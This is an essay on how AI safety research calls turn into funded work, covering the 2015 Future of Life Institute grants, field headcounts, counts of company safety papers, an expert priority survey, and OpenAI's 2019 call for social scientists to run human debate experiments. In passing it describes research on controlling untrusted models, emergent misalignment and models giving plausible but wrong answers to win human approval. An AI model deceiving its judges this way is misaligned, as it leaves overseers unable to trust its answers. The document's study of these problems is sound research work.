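# Why AI safety research proposals stall, and what turns them into funded, staffed projects

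## How a research call becomes a staffed project

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because the systems behave in ways their makers did not intend or because people misuse them. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that make behaviour more reliable, and try to work out what happens inside neural networks. The rest of the field covers law, policy, economics and forecasting. Some researchers work at companies that build the most capable systems, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others work in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, nonprofits such as METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

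People in this field often publish research calls, which are public statements that certain research is needed. A call may be a paper, an open letter, an agenda or a funder's announcement. It gets follow-through when someone pays named people to work on the problem it describes and those people report results. A call can collect thousands of signatures and get no follow-through. The follow-through can also be disappointing, with the people who were funded continuing the work they were already doing.

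### How many people there are to answer a call

Few people are available to staff a research call. Stephen McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two half-time researchers count as one. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 do technical research, and the other 500 do non-technical work such as policy analysis and campaigning.

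He searched for organisations that work on AI safety, using the web and Google's automated research tool Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one do such work. Where an organisation has wider interests, he guessed what fraction of its people work on AI safety. He estimated that there are 620 people in 68 active technical organisations and 489 in 45 others. More than half of the technical organisations have five people or fewer, which matters to anyone who hopes that an existing group will take on a new problem.

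Readers who work at the listed organizations found some counts too low and others too high. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while McAleese had listed 10. McAleese listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone there thought perhaps a quarter of them should count. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears on the technical list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Chinese institutes are mostly missing. The company figures also look low, with 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic.

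A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, thinks the total is too low for much the same reasons. (Grantmakers find, investigate and recommend projects for a funder to pay for.) In this grantmaker's view, McAleese undercounted safety staff at the AI companies and missed academics whose work bears on safety but whose departments don't advertise it. Someone else had extended McAleese's growth curve to estimate about 1,400 people at a later date. The grantmaker expected even that to be an underestimate, but was speaking personally and had no better number to offer. The visible overcounts come to a few dozen people and the undercounts probably to hundreds, so it makes sense to treat 1,100 as a minimum.

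The growth curve is less reliable than the total. McAleese fitted an exponential of 21% a year to technical staff, but he assumed that each organisation had its present headcount from the year it was founded. A group that started in 2015 and has ten people in 2025 counts as ten people in every year between. The curve therefore tracks when today's organisations were founded, weighted by their current size. His two totals imply growth nearer 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, though part of that rise must come from a more complete list.

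### The steps between a call and a result

Between the publication of a call and the first result, a number of people have to do rather ordinary things, roughly in this order.

1. Someone takes ownership of the problem, in the sense of answering for whether the work happens. Without an owner, the call becomes a list that everybody cites and nobody works from.
2. The owner cuts the problem into tasks that a newcomer can start on. "Keep a very capable system under human control" is not a job description. If this step fails, applicants cannot tell what to propose, or they propose their existing research under a new title.
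3. A funder commits money for a stated purpose and period. Failure here may be praise with no budget attached, or a budget that does not cover a salary.
4. Grantmakers choose among the applicants. They can reject good people for lack of time to investigate them, and good people can give up on a slow or confusing process.
5. The winners hire. They may find nobody with the right skills, or find promising beginners and have no mentor for them, a mentor being an experienced researcher who sets the problem and supervises the newcomer's work.
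6. The new staff get data and compute, which is the processor time needed to train AI models and run experiments on them. Staff who lack either end up studying systems too small or too old to bear on the question.
7. Someone looks at the results and renews the funding. Otherwise the team disperses at about the time its members have learned the subject.

Funders differ in how much of this work they do themselves. In open-call grantmaking, a funder invites applications and chooses among them. The invitation is usually a request for proposals (RFP), which lists the topics the funder wants to support. Applicants then have to take ownership of the problem and divide it into tasks. In active grantmaking, the funder identifies a missing project, recruits someone to found it, and pays for it. This takes more work per grant, but the problem has an owner from the first day. Fieldbuilding increases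 the number and skill of people in a research field, so it mostly makes hiring easier. It includes courses, incubators for new organisations, and fellowships, which are paid programmes, lasting some months, in which newcomers do research under a mentor.

Money helps with most of these steps, but whether it helps with dividing the work into tasks is disputed. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, an essay from a time when donors seemed to have more money than they could place, argues that supervision and organisations are what is scarce. A hire without a track record needs supervision from someone trusted, so a group can grow only as fast as it can supervise. The number of new groups is limited too, because grantmakers cannot investigate strangers in any depth and so fund founders who already have reputations. The essay suggests that a real investigation would take a long conversation with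 the applicant every day for a week, rather than a one-hour interview.

One commenter replied that the problem is more basic, because nobody understands AI safety well enough to say which questions to ask or which skills to teach. The commenter added that existing organisations cannot absorb more people because they do not know how to divide the problem into parts that people can work on in parallel. The essayist answered that there were enough untested questions about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to keep one supervised newcomer busy, and that spare ideas are good enough for training. The commenter agreed that this could work at a small scale, but warned that if funders put a lot of money into work whose goal nobody can state, applicants will learn to look good to whoever makes the funding decisions.

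The essayist's view has held up better than the commenter might have expected, at least in some areas. Experimental work on language models can be divided into projects small enough for newcomers, and such experiments, together with work on interpreting the models' internals, fill the largest technical categories in McAleese's count. The objection is still reasonable for calls about less hands-on work. One funder had also already seen applicants learn to look good, as the warning described.

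### The 2015 open letter and its grants

That funder had contributed to a competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that started in 2014 with only volunteers. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The conference led to an open letter, the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and an attached document gave examples of possible research. The signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the founders of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The counter on the institute's page shows 11,251 signatures.

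The letter was vague as a research call. It was short and included no budget or names of people to do the work, but one of its signatories, Musk, was very rich. On 15 January, CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that studies risks to human survival, reported that he had given $10 million for a grants programme, which the institute would run. Musk said he gave the money because leading researchers were saying that AI safety mattered, as the letter showed, and he agreed with them. The request for proposals followed on 22 January, only eleven days after the letter (Kumar, 2016, *Grants Timeline*).

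The drawback of this speed was that nobody had divided the problem into tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered computer scientists four broad headings. Verification meant proving that a system has certain formal properties, and validity meant ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't still behave in unwanted ways. Security covered deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control covered human control of a running system. Other headings covered law, ethics, economics and education, and projects outside the listed topics were eligible if they aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science and a fifth on policy, with the rest split equally between education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics. It did not require earlier publications on the subject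 because it hoped to attract people from outside the field.

Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and then joined it as a second funder. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) argued that it was too early to know which directions would matter, so many approaches were better than a few. That is a fair defence of an open call in a young field, but some applicants told the foundation that they could not tell what kinds of research were eligible.

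Two conditions on Musk's gift nearly got in the way of spending it: the first competition could use only $6 million, and the institute had to pay that out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants asked for the same amount each year, so funding a one-year project would use up some of the first year's $2 million and leave money in the second and third years with no project to spend it on. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which paid for shorter projects among others, and its staff searched the applications for projects that could be spread over a longer period. Many applicants agreed to the longer schedule. About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute.

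Selection had two stages. Applicants had until 1 March, under six weeks, to send a summary of 300 to 500 words (longer for a proposed research centre), a short budget and a CV. The institute invited the best applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May, which outside experts reviewed. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 of almost 300 proposals had won, about one in eight, with planned funding of about $7 million. The largest grant listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* was $1.5 million to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The institute's later archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total awarded at $6.5 million. At that total, the other 36 grants averaged about $140,000 each, for up to three years of work.

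The small size of the grants was partly deliberate. Prompted by first-round reviewers, the institute advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, although the RFP had offered project grants of $100,000 to $500,000. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing because the full application was long and the likely grant had shrunk, but they stayed. Other applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds, and the foundation suspected this was partly why so few of the winning projects were in deep learning. It never got to ask them why they left. If the suspicion is right, the pressure on budgets did real damage, because deep learning underlies nearly every AI system that safety researchers now worry about.

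The grants arrived on 1 September 2015, less than eight months after the letter. Open Philanthropy was surprised by how small the budgets were, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Many of the three-year projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would expect a single graduate student to cost. One winner, AI Impacts, which studies when and how AI might reach human level, received $49,310. Together with $8,700 from an Oxford institute, this was enough to fund one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

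Winners at universities also found it harder to plan a hire and get the university's approval for one, because the structure of the institute's funding made a three-year grant legally three consecutive one-year grants. The rules permitted a "modest allowance" for equipment and computers. This limit hardly mattered to lawyers or logicians, but a group that wanted to train neural networks would have had to find most of its processors elsewhere.

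### What the grants produced, and where the grantees went

The early output was respectable. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) reports that grantees published over 40 academic works and 10 news articles in a year and a half. By April 2017, the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Named people had money for the problem and were reporting results, so the letter got its follow-through by the definition above.

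It is harder to tell how much of this was new safety work. Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants after 18 months. Its programme officer Daniel Dewey judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and the foundation thought another nine were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Those nine would probably not have happened without the competition. The foundation was less enthusiastic about the rest, and thought at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy would have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants had gone to people and organisations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and several of these recipients would probably also have done something similar without the grants. The foundation also became more worried about proposals that address safety in name only, while the researchers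 continue work they would have done anyway.

These judgements are likely to be generous. The foundation was assessing its own investment and, as it admitted, had not evaluated the projects in depth. Dewey had helped the institute run the competition, and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. Even so, only about 13 of the 37 projects were ones the foundation was clearly glad to see funded.

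The effects on other funders may have mattered as much as the papers. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, contacted Stuart Russell in part because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell had more influence over government calls for proposals than it had thought. It also wondered whether the publicity had contributed to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no evidence of a connection.

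The first round's one-year grants ended in August 2016 and its multi-year grants in August 2018. The institute had kept back $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas proved most promising, and it opened a second round, the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, for projects starting on 1 September 2018. A new grant could therefore begin the day after a multi-year grant ended, but researchers with one-year grants faced a two-year gap.

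The odds had also got worse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million, and the institute had $2 million to give. It made ten grants, so about one team in 18 succeeded, and the institute gave about four cents for every dollar requested. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the grants by name and amount. The topic had narrowed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. At least two of the ten recipients had led projects in the first round. Owain Evans of Oxford won $225,000 this time, and Stefano Ermon of Stanford won $100,000. The other first-round teams had to look elsewhere for money, and some found it. Open Philanthropy, for example, made its own grants to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches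 reasoning skills, and to the summer school that the center ran.

The institute has published little about what the first-round grantees did afterwards. In July 2018, when the last grants were about to run out, its co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna still credited the round with "over 40 papers", about the same number as 18 months earlier. The archive page marks the programme as completed but still describes the projects in the future tense, as their proposals did.

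A few grantees are easy to trace through McAleese's 2025 list. Evans has a small organisation called Truthful AI. Jacob Steinhardt, who held the summer school grant as a doctoral student, has a research group of nine. AI Impacts is still running, with three people. Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed in 2024. The list classes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Benja Fallenstein had a grant to study toy models of advanced AI, as a technical organisation until 2024 and as an advocacy group after that.

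The grants can't be credited with all the careers that lasted. Fallenstein, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, had signed the open letter as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so they were working in the field before the grants existed. Vincent Conitzer's 2015 project aimed to build a system that could make plausible moral judgements, combining computer science with philosophy and psychology. He is also on McAleese's list, with a group of eight that works on how several AI systems can behave well together, but McAleese dates that group to 2022, four years after the last of the 2015 grants had run out.

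## How published safety research compares with stated priorities

Specialists rank Conitzer's current subject, how AI systems interact with one another, as a high priority, but hardly anyone works on it as a safety problem. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure mismatches like this one by counting papers, polling specialists or estimating staff. A mismatch does not prove that a research call failed. The work may be going on unpublished, or qualified researchers may have considered the idea and rejected it.

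### What three companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They listed eleven approaches to building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help with large-scale misuse. They drew the list from existing research agendas, overviews of the field and consultations with experts, so every approach on it had people calling for it.

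They then looked for papers on the companies' websites and on the preprint server where most machine-learning research appears. On the server, they searched titles for safety terms and kept papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. They assigned each paper to the one approach it fitted best.

| Approach | What the researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including judgements people find hard to make | 31 |
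| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out how a model reasons from the numbers inside it | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce models' attempts to gain resources or influence | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report accurately what they believe | 3 |
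| Safety by design | Look for new ways of building AI that come with strong guarantees | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build small examples of bad behaviour on purpose, to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Design safeguards that hold even if the model works against them | 0 |

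The total is 80 papers, and the top four approaches account for 69 of them. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* still gives a total of 61 because it is a web summary of the first version, which left out relevant papers due to an error in the code. The correction also cut the number of approaches with no papers from three to two, so the small numbers at the bottom of the table are somewhat uncertain.

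The zero for multi-agent safety is the most misleading. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and similar behaviour among AI systems. Delaney and colleagues point out that such papers fell outside the count for reasons like having a first author at another institution or a title without any of the search terms. The team did not describe its work as safety research, so a stricter reader might still exclude it. But DeepMind was still in a different position from a company with nobody working on the subject.

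The zero for control is easier to explain, because companies had had little time to take up the idea. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that framed its work as control. It came from the nonprofit Redwood Research and was still new when they finished counting.

A paper count also misses what companies publish in other forms. OpenAI releases a "system card" with each major model, describing the tests it ran. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field by a research consultancy, these cards run to 60 pages and contain much of the company's public safety work. The table also wouldn't show how much effort went into each paper or how much compute a company gives its safety staff, which OpenAI has made a public pledge about.

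### Why companies would skip an approach

Some safety research stays unpublished for good reasons. A paper on defending a model can help attackers, and one on making models more reliable can help competitors. Delaney and colleagues could not count unpublished work, so they asked which kinds of research a company would have reason to do whether or not it published the results. They considered the company's reputation, the regulations it faces or expects, and whether the research makes its products more useful.

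Human feedback research does well on all of these. The standard method trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer, which makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult its users. More speculative forms of the research, such as having two AI systems debate before a human judge, are years from being useful, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to give them less attention. So human feedback can include neglected proposals even though it is the category with the most papers.

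Interpretability has a weaker commercial case. Customers don't see it, though it attracts technical recruits and might help companies comply with rules that require AI decisions to be explainable. The large number of interpretability papers may simply reflect Anthropic's interests. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but their table has 19, so Anthropic's exact share is uncertain.

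A large number of papers on safety evaluations could be falsely reassuring. Companies have good reason to develop tests, since regulators increasingly ask for them, but also to develop ones their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought that governments and philanthropists should support evaluations regardless of how much companies were doing.

Companies' incentives mostly discourage research in the areas at the bottom of the table. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public and will create evidence that it knew of a danger, which could be used against it in a negligence case. When systems from several companies cause harm together, it is hard to assign blame, so each company has less reason to prevent the harm. Safety by design would mean moving away from deep learning, which all three companies' products depend on.

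Delaney and colleagues predicted that these three approaches would make slow progress without outside money. They expected the companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, at least if early results were promising.

The count stops in July 2024, but Arb Research's 2025 review allows a rough check on the predictions. The prediction about control looks right. Arb lists 22 pieces of work on control from 2025, and the groups involved include all three companies, Redwood and the UK's AI Security Institute.

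The prediction about model organisms looks wrong. One of the most active topics in the 2025 review is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Researchers study it by making such models on purpose. Arb lists 17 pieces of work on it, and the people it names include Owain Evans, who won grants in both of the Future of Life Institute's rounds. OpenAI's researchers also published on it. Delaney and colleagues had left the values of companies' staff out of their analysis, and had noted that Anthropic might carry on with model organisms regardless. Even so, a topic that looked commercially unattractive in 2024 was popular a year later, so incentives provide only a reasonable first guess at what companies will do in private.

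### Research on systems already in use

Delaney and colleagues looked only at research on building safe systems. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) also examined who studies what happens once people are using them. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) and six leading US universities. They used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help identify papers on safety and reliability, and searched titles and abstracts for particular risks. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

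"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" reports 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, but that total may count the safety papers twice. Its table lists 2,157 corporate papers and 6,104 academic ones, or 8,261 together, and adding the 1,178 safety papers gives exactly 9,439. Safety makes up 18% of the companies' papers and 13% of the universities' if the 8,261 already includes the safety papers, or 15% and 12% if it doesn't. Either way, safety was a larger share of the companies' published research than of the universities'.

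The companies publish little research on some of the risks they themselves rate among the highest. Strauss and colleagues give persuasion and misinformation as examples. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with persuasion, misinformation, medical or financial uses, disclosures, or business liabilities such as copyright violations and false answers. Their safety work increasingly concerns training and testing models before release.

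Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of it. A company that studies the harm its product does may lose customers or produce evidence for people suing it. They point to lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why the universities' share was only 6%, since they have no commercial chatbots to protect.

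Their other explanation, limited access to data, fits the universities better. The companies hold the records of what people ask deployed systems and how the systems respond, and outside researchers can rarely see them. If that is the main obstacle, even generous grants for research on deployed systems could attract few good proposals. Strauss and colleagues ask for structured access to these records, probably with legal protection for the companies that provide it.

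Counting citations as well as papers does more to allow for differences between papers than Delaney and colleagues' approach. After the adjustment for shared authorship, the companies' papers on generative AI averaged about 78 citations each, against 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The topics companies choose therefore strongly influence what other researchers read. However, citations measure how much notice a paper gets, and many highly cited AI papers have not made any system safer.

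The 4% and 6% could be too low, because a keyword search misses papers that use different words, and 92 papers had no abstract to search. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards and research from universities beyond their six, so they would miss a medical school elsewhere that studies chatbots' advice to patients. These omissions probably don't overturn the finding, but it covers only eleven institutions.

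### What specialists rank highly, and who works on it

The approaches in the company count came from existing agendas and were not ranked. To get a ranking from specialists, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025, *Expert Survey*) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

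The respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

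Forecasting which new abilities appear as models get bigger ranked first, with 5.00 for importance multiplied by 4.25 for tractability giving a score of 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ranked second, and tests for deception and related behaviour ranked third. Multi-agent research topics ranked 7th, 8th and 11th, while abstract machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom.

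The exact order means little because there were few ratings. Respondents rated about five areas each on average, so each area had fewer than three raters on average, and O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 of the 105 areas for lack of ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third. The results are more reliable for uncovering abilities that a model hides or that nobody has tested for, which scored 18.59 with 16 raters, and for evaluation methods, which scored 17.40 with at least 14.

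Many respondents were probably rating their own field, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had used to illustrate each area. That makes it less impressive that all but one of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias. It should inflate scores in every field, though, so the differences between fields are somewhat more informative than the scores themselves.

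Arb Research's review includes estimates of how many people do the work, which can be compared with some of these scores. Arb and O'Brien's group divided the field differently, so the pairings below are approximate.

| Research area | Promise score from O'Brien and colleagues | Raters | Full-time staff estimated by Arb Research | Pieces of work Arb lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety (three areas in the survey, two in the review) | 17.63 to 18.35 | 6–7 per area | 20–25 | 24 |
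| Applying interpretability methods, set beside reverse engineering and sparse coding | 17.50 | 7–8 | 150–300 | 77 |
| Control of untrusted models | 17.00 | 4 | 5–50 | 22 |
| Getting at knowledge a model has but does not state | 13.81 | 8 | 20–40 | 9 |

Reverse engineering works out which parts of a model carry out which computations, and sparse coding splits a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Together they have between six and fifteen times as many people as multi-agent safety, although the promise scores are almost the same. The true number for multi-agent safety may be lower than 20, because Arb's two entries name several of the same people, including Conitzer. If Arb counted his group of eight, it makes up a large part of the total.

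The table also shows that paper counts can be a poor measure of effort. Interpretability has only about three times as many listed pieces of work as multi-agent safety, so the imbalance looks fairly mild from the lists alone.

Arb's staff numbers are rough, with a range of 5 to 50 for control. Its researchers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and say they are not specialists in most of the subjects. A reader of the LessWrong copy, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), found that the entry on the company AE Studio had working links to three pieces of work but gave them titles that did not exist, apparently invented by a language model. The titles have since changed, and a wrong title is weak evidence of a wrong headcount, but the mistake is consistent with how quickly the work was done. Even with large errors, the numbers can show a gap as wide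 as the one between multi-agent safety and interpretability, but not smaller differences.

Arb's review lists substantial work in other highly ranked areas, with 34 pieces on general capability tests and 57 on deliberate attacks that probe for weaknesses. It lists only six on tests for weapons of mass destruction, although such tests ranked second in the survey. That count may greatly understate the work being done, because the review mostly leaves out misuse and researchers have security reasons to keep results about weapons private.

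### When a proposal deserves to be neglected

A count of papers cannot show why almost nobody has taken up a problem that has been on published agendas for years. Perhaps no funder paid for it, or no one with the right skills was free. Or perhaps the people who understood it best thought the research would not work, in which case leaving it alone was good judgement. Delaney and colleagues did not assess how promising each approach was, and they warned readers not to choose grants from the count alone.

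They also discuss agent foundations, which tries to give precise mathematical accounts of ideas such as agency and intelligence, in the hope of designing safer systems from first principles. They classed it under safety by design, a category in which the companies had published two papers in total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long been one of the main advocates of agent foundations, but moved away from it in 2024 because the institute was "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. A funder who looked only at the paper count would have thought the area was neglected and needed funding, just as a group with years of experience was leaving it.

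Popularity is no better as a guide. Arb estimates that 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding, and the 2025 review lists 44 pieces of work. One of the critiques it cites is from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which reported negative results on practical tasks and deprioritized such research. People take time to leave a field after the evidence turns against it, just as they take time to enter one.

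Of these studies, the survey comes closest to separating neglected ideas from bad ones, because O'Brien and colleagues asked about both importance and tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would produce progress. Respondents gave research on a model's unstated knowledge 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces had the widest gap, 4.75 against 2.75. A low tractability score does not make a proposal bad. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that several of the security problems need larger programmes lasting more than two years, so the question's budget and time limit put them at a disadvantage. The same limits disadvantaged safety by design, although a British government agency is funding one version of the idea with £59 million.

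Multi-agent safety is harder to dismiss as a bad idea. Its three areas scored between 3.86 and 4.14 for tractability, so most raters thought a modest amount of money would help. There were few raters, and they were probably judging their own subject, but there is also some support from outside the survey. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that funds this kind of research. Senior people at both companies evidently thought the subject worth funding, yet Delaney and colleagues found no papers from either company to classify as multi-agent safety.

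## The 2019 call for social scientists and the UK fund that took it up

Human feedback, the subject of more company safety papers than any other approach, works only if people give good feedback. Whether they do is partly a question for psychologists. In February 2019, two OpenAI researchers, Irving and Askell, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which called for psychologists' help with experiments on how well people judge what AI systems tell them. OpenAI started such experiments within months, but the work declined after 2020. In 2025, a British government fund included many of the same questions in its agenda. By then, Irving was chief scientist of the institute that runs the fund.

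### Why the judges matter

OpenAI hoped to use human feedback to teach AI systems human values, but a system trained this way also learns its raters' mistakes. Raters may lack the medical or legal knowledge a question requires, have too little time to think, or hold prejudices they would reject on reflection. Irving and Askell expected this problem to get worse as AI systems improve, because a capable system can give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways nobody notices. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a system that learns only from people's approval may not distinguish what is true from what people approve of.

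One possible remedy is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In Irving and Askell's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The traveller knew nothing about passport times but can follow the exchange and choose Bali. The systems train by debating repeatedly, and the hope is that honesty wins because an opponent can expose a lie.

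The 2018 paper includes a mathematical argument for this hope. In it, the judge is a computer that has time only for quick checks. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Most theorists believe that many of those questions are far beyond what the judge could settle alone. But the theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in the checks, which is not true of human judges.

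Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who drops the bias when someone points it out should do better with debaters than without them. A judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed will reward the system that confirms it most skilfully, and training will then reinforce that behaviour. They guessed that debate helps when judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm when they are below it, but they did not know which side most people are on.

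### Debates with people in every part

In 2019 no AI system could hold a debate like this in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having two people take the AI systems' place and debate in front of a human judge. Such an experiment needs no machine learning, so a psychologist who knows nothing about machine learning can run it. The aim is to find out whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given kind of question and judge.

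OpenAI had already built a website for a very simple version, which works like this:

1. The organiser picks a photograph of a cat or a dog and shows it to both debaters but not to the judge.
2. One debater argues for the animal that is really in the picture, and the other lies.
3. They take turns making claims about the picture. They can draw rectangles on it to show which part they mean, but the judge sees only the rectangles.
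4. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel to the judge. This is the only evidence that cannot be a lie.
5. The judge decides who was telling the truth.

In Irving and Askell's example, the animal is a puppy. The honest debater outlines a long, floppy ear, and the liar outlines part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed one. The honest debater says that part of the cat's head would then have to be where there is only brick. The liar answers that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater points to a small rectangle and says that it would then contain an edge, but it is all one colour. One pixel could now settle the disagreement, and the liar resigns.

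The honest debater usually won these games, but Irving and Askell put little trust in the result. A judge can ask both players to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as they can. The honest player only has to describe what is there, while the liar has to invent a consistent picture quickly and may stumble. An AI system might invent details as fluently as it describes them, so experimenters learn little about debates between AI systems from judges who win this way. Irving and Askell hoped experienced experimenters would catch this sort of flaw.

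They had also tried a few debates between specialists at OpenAI on theoretical computer science, with laypeople judging. Each debater could quote a little of Wikipedia accurately and lie about everything else. The liar won one debate in which the layperson in the room had misunderstood the question. The honest debater had little chance to find out what the layperson was thinking and never corrected this. In the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Every judge picked the honest debater, including those who only read the transcript. Two debates among colleagues prove very little, but they gave Irving and Askell reason to think that the rules of a debate matter a great deal.

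Good experiments of this kind are hard to design. The experimenters have to know the right answer to score the judge, but it must not be obvious to the judge. The debaters have to know more than the judge and also lie well, which most experts have never practised. If honesty wins only because people are poor liars, the result will be falsely reassuring.

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether some people are reliably better judges than others, whether the skill carries over between subjects, and whether training or teamwork improves it. They took Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as their model. Tetlock had found that some amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, predicted world events better than many professionals, and that a short course in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped for "superjudges", and thought it would be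 worth knowing early whom to recruit, because training a very advanced system might eventually take tens of thousands of people making millions of short judgements.

The call was far more specific than the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter. A psychologist could have read it and started planning an experiment the same week. But it included no funding for anyone outside OpenAI. Irving and Askell suggested that interested social scientists talk to AI safety researchers, and OpenAI invited them to apply for a job.

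### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI advertised full-time posts for social scientists when it announced its paper *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019). Askell had already made the paper's argument at a conference in London in 2018, and several OpenAI researchers had helped organise a workshop at a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences.

By the second half of 2019, OpenAI had a team called Reflection-Humans. *Writeup*, by Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes two quarters of the team's work and traces it to the original debate paper and the 2019 call. The team looked for ways a judge who wasn't an expert could get correct and helpful answers from experts. The main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, and OpenAI paid contractors to take part in the debates.

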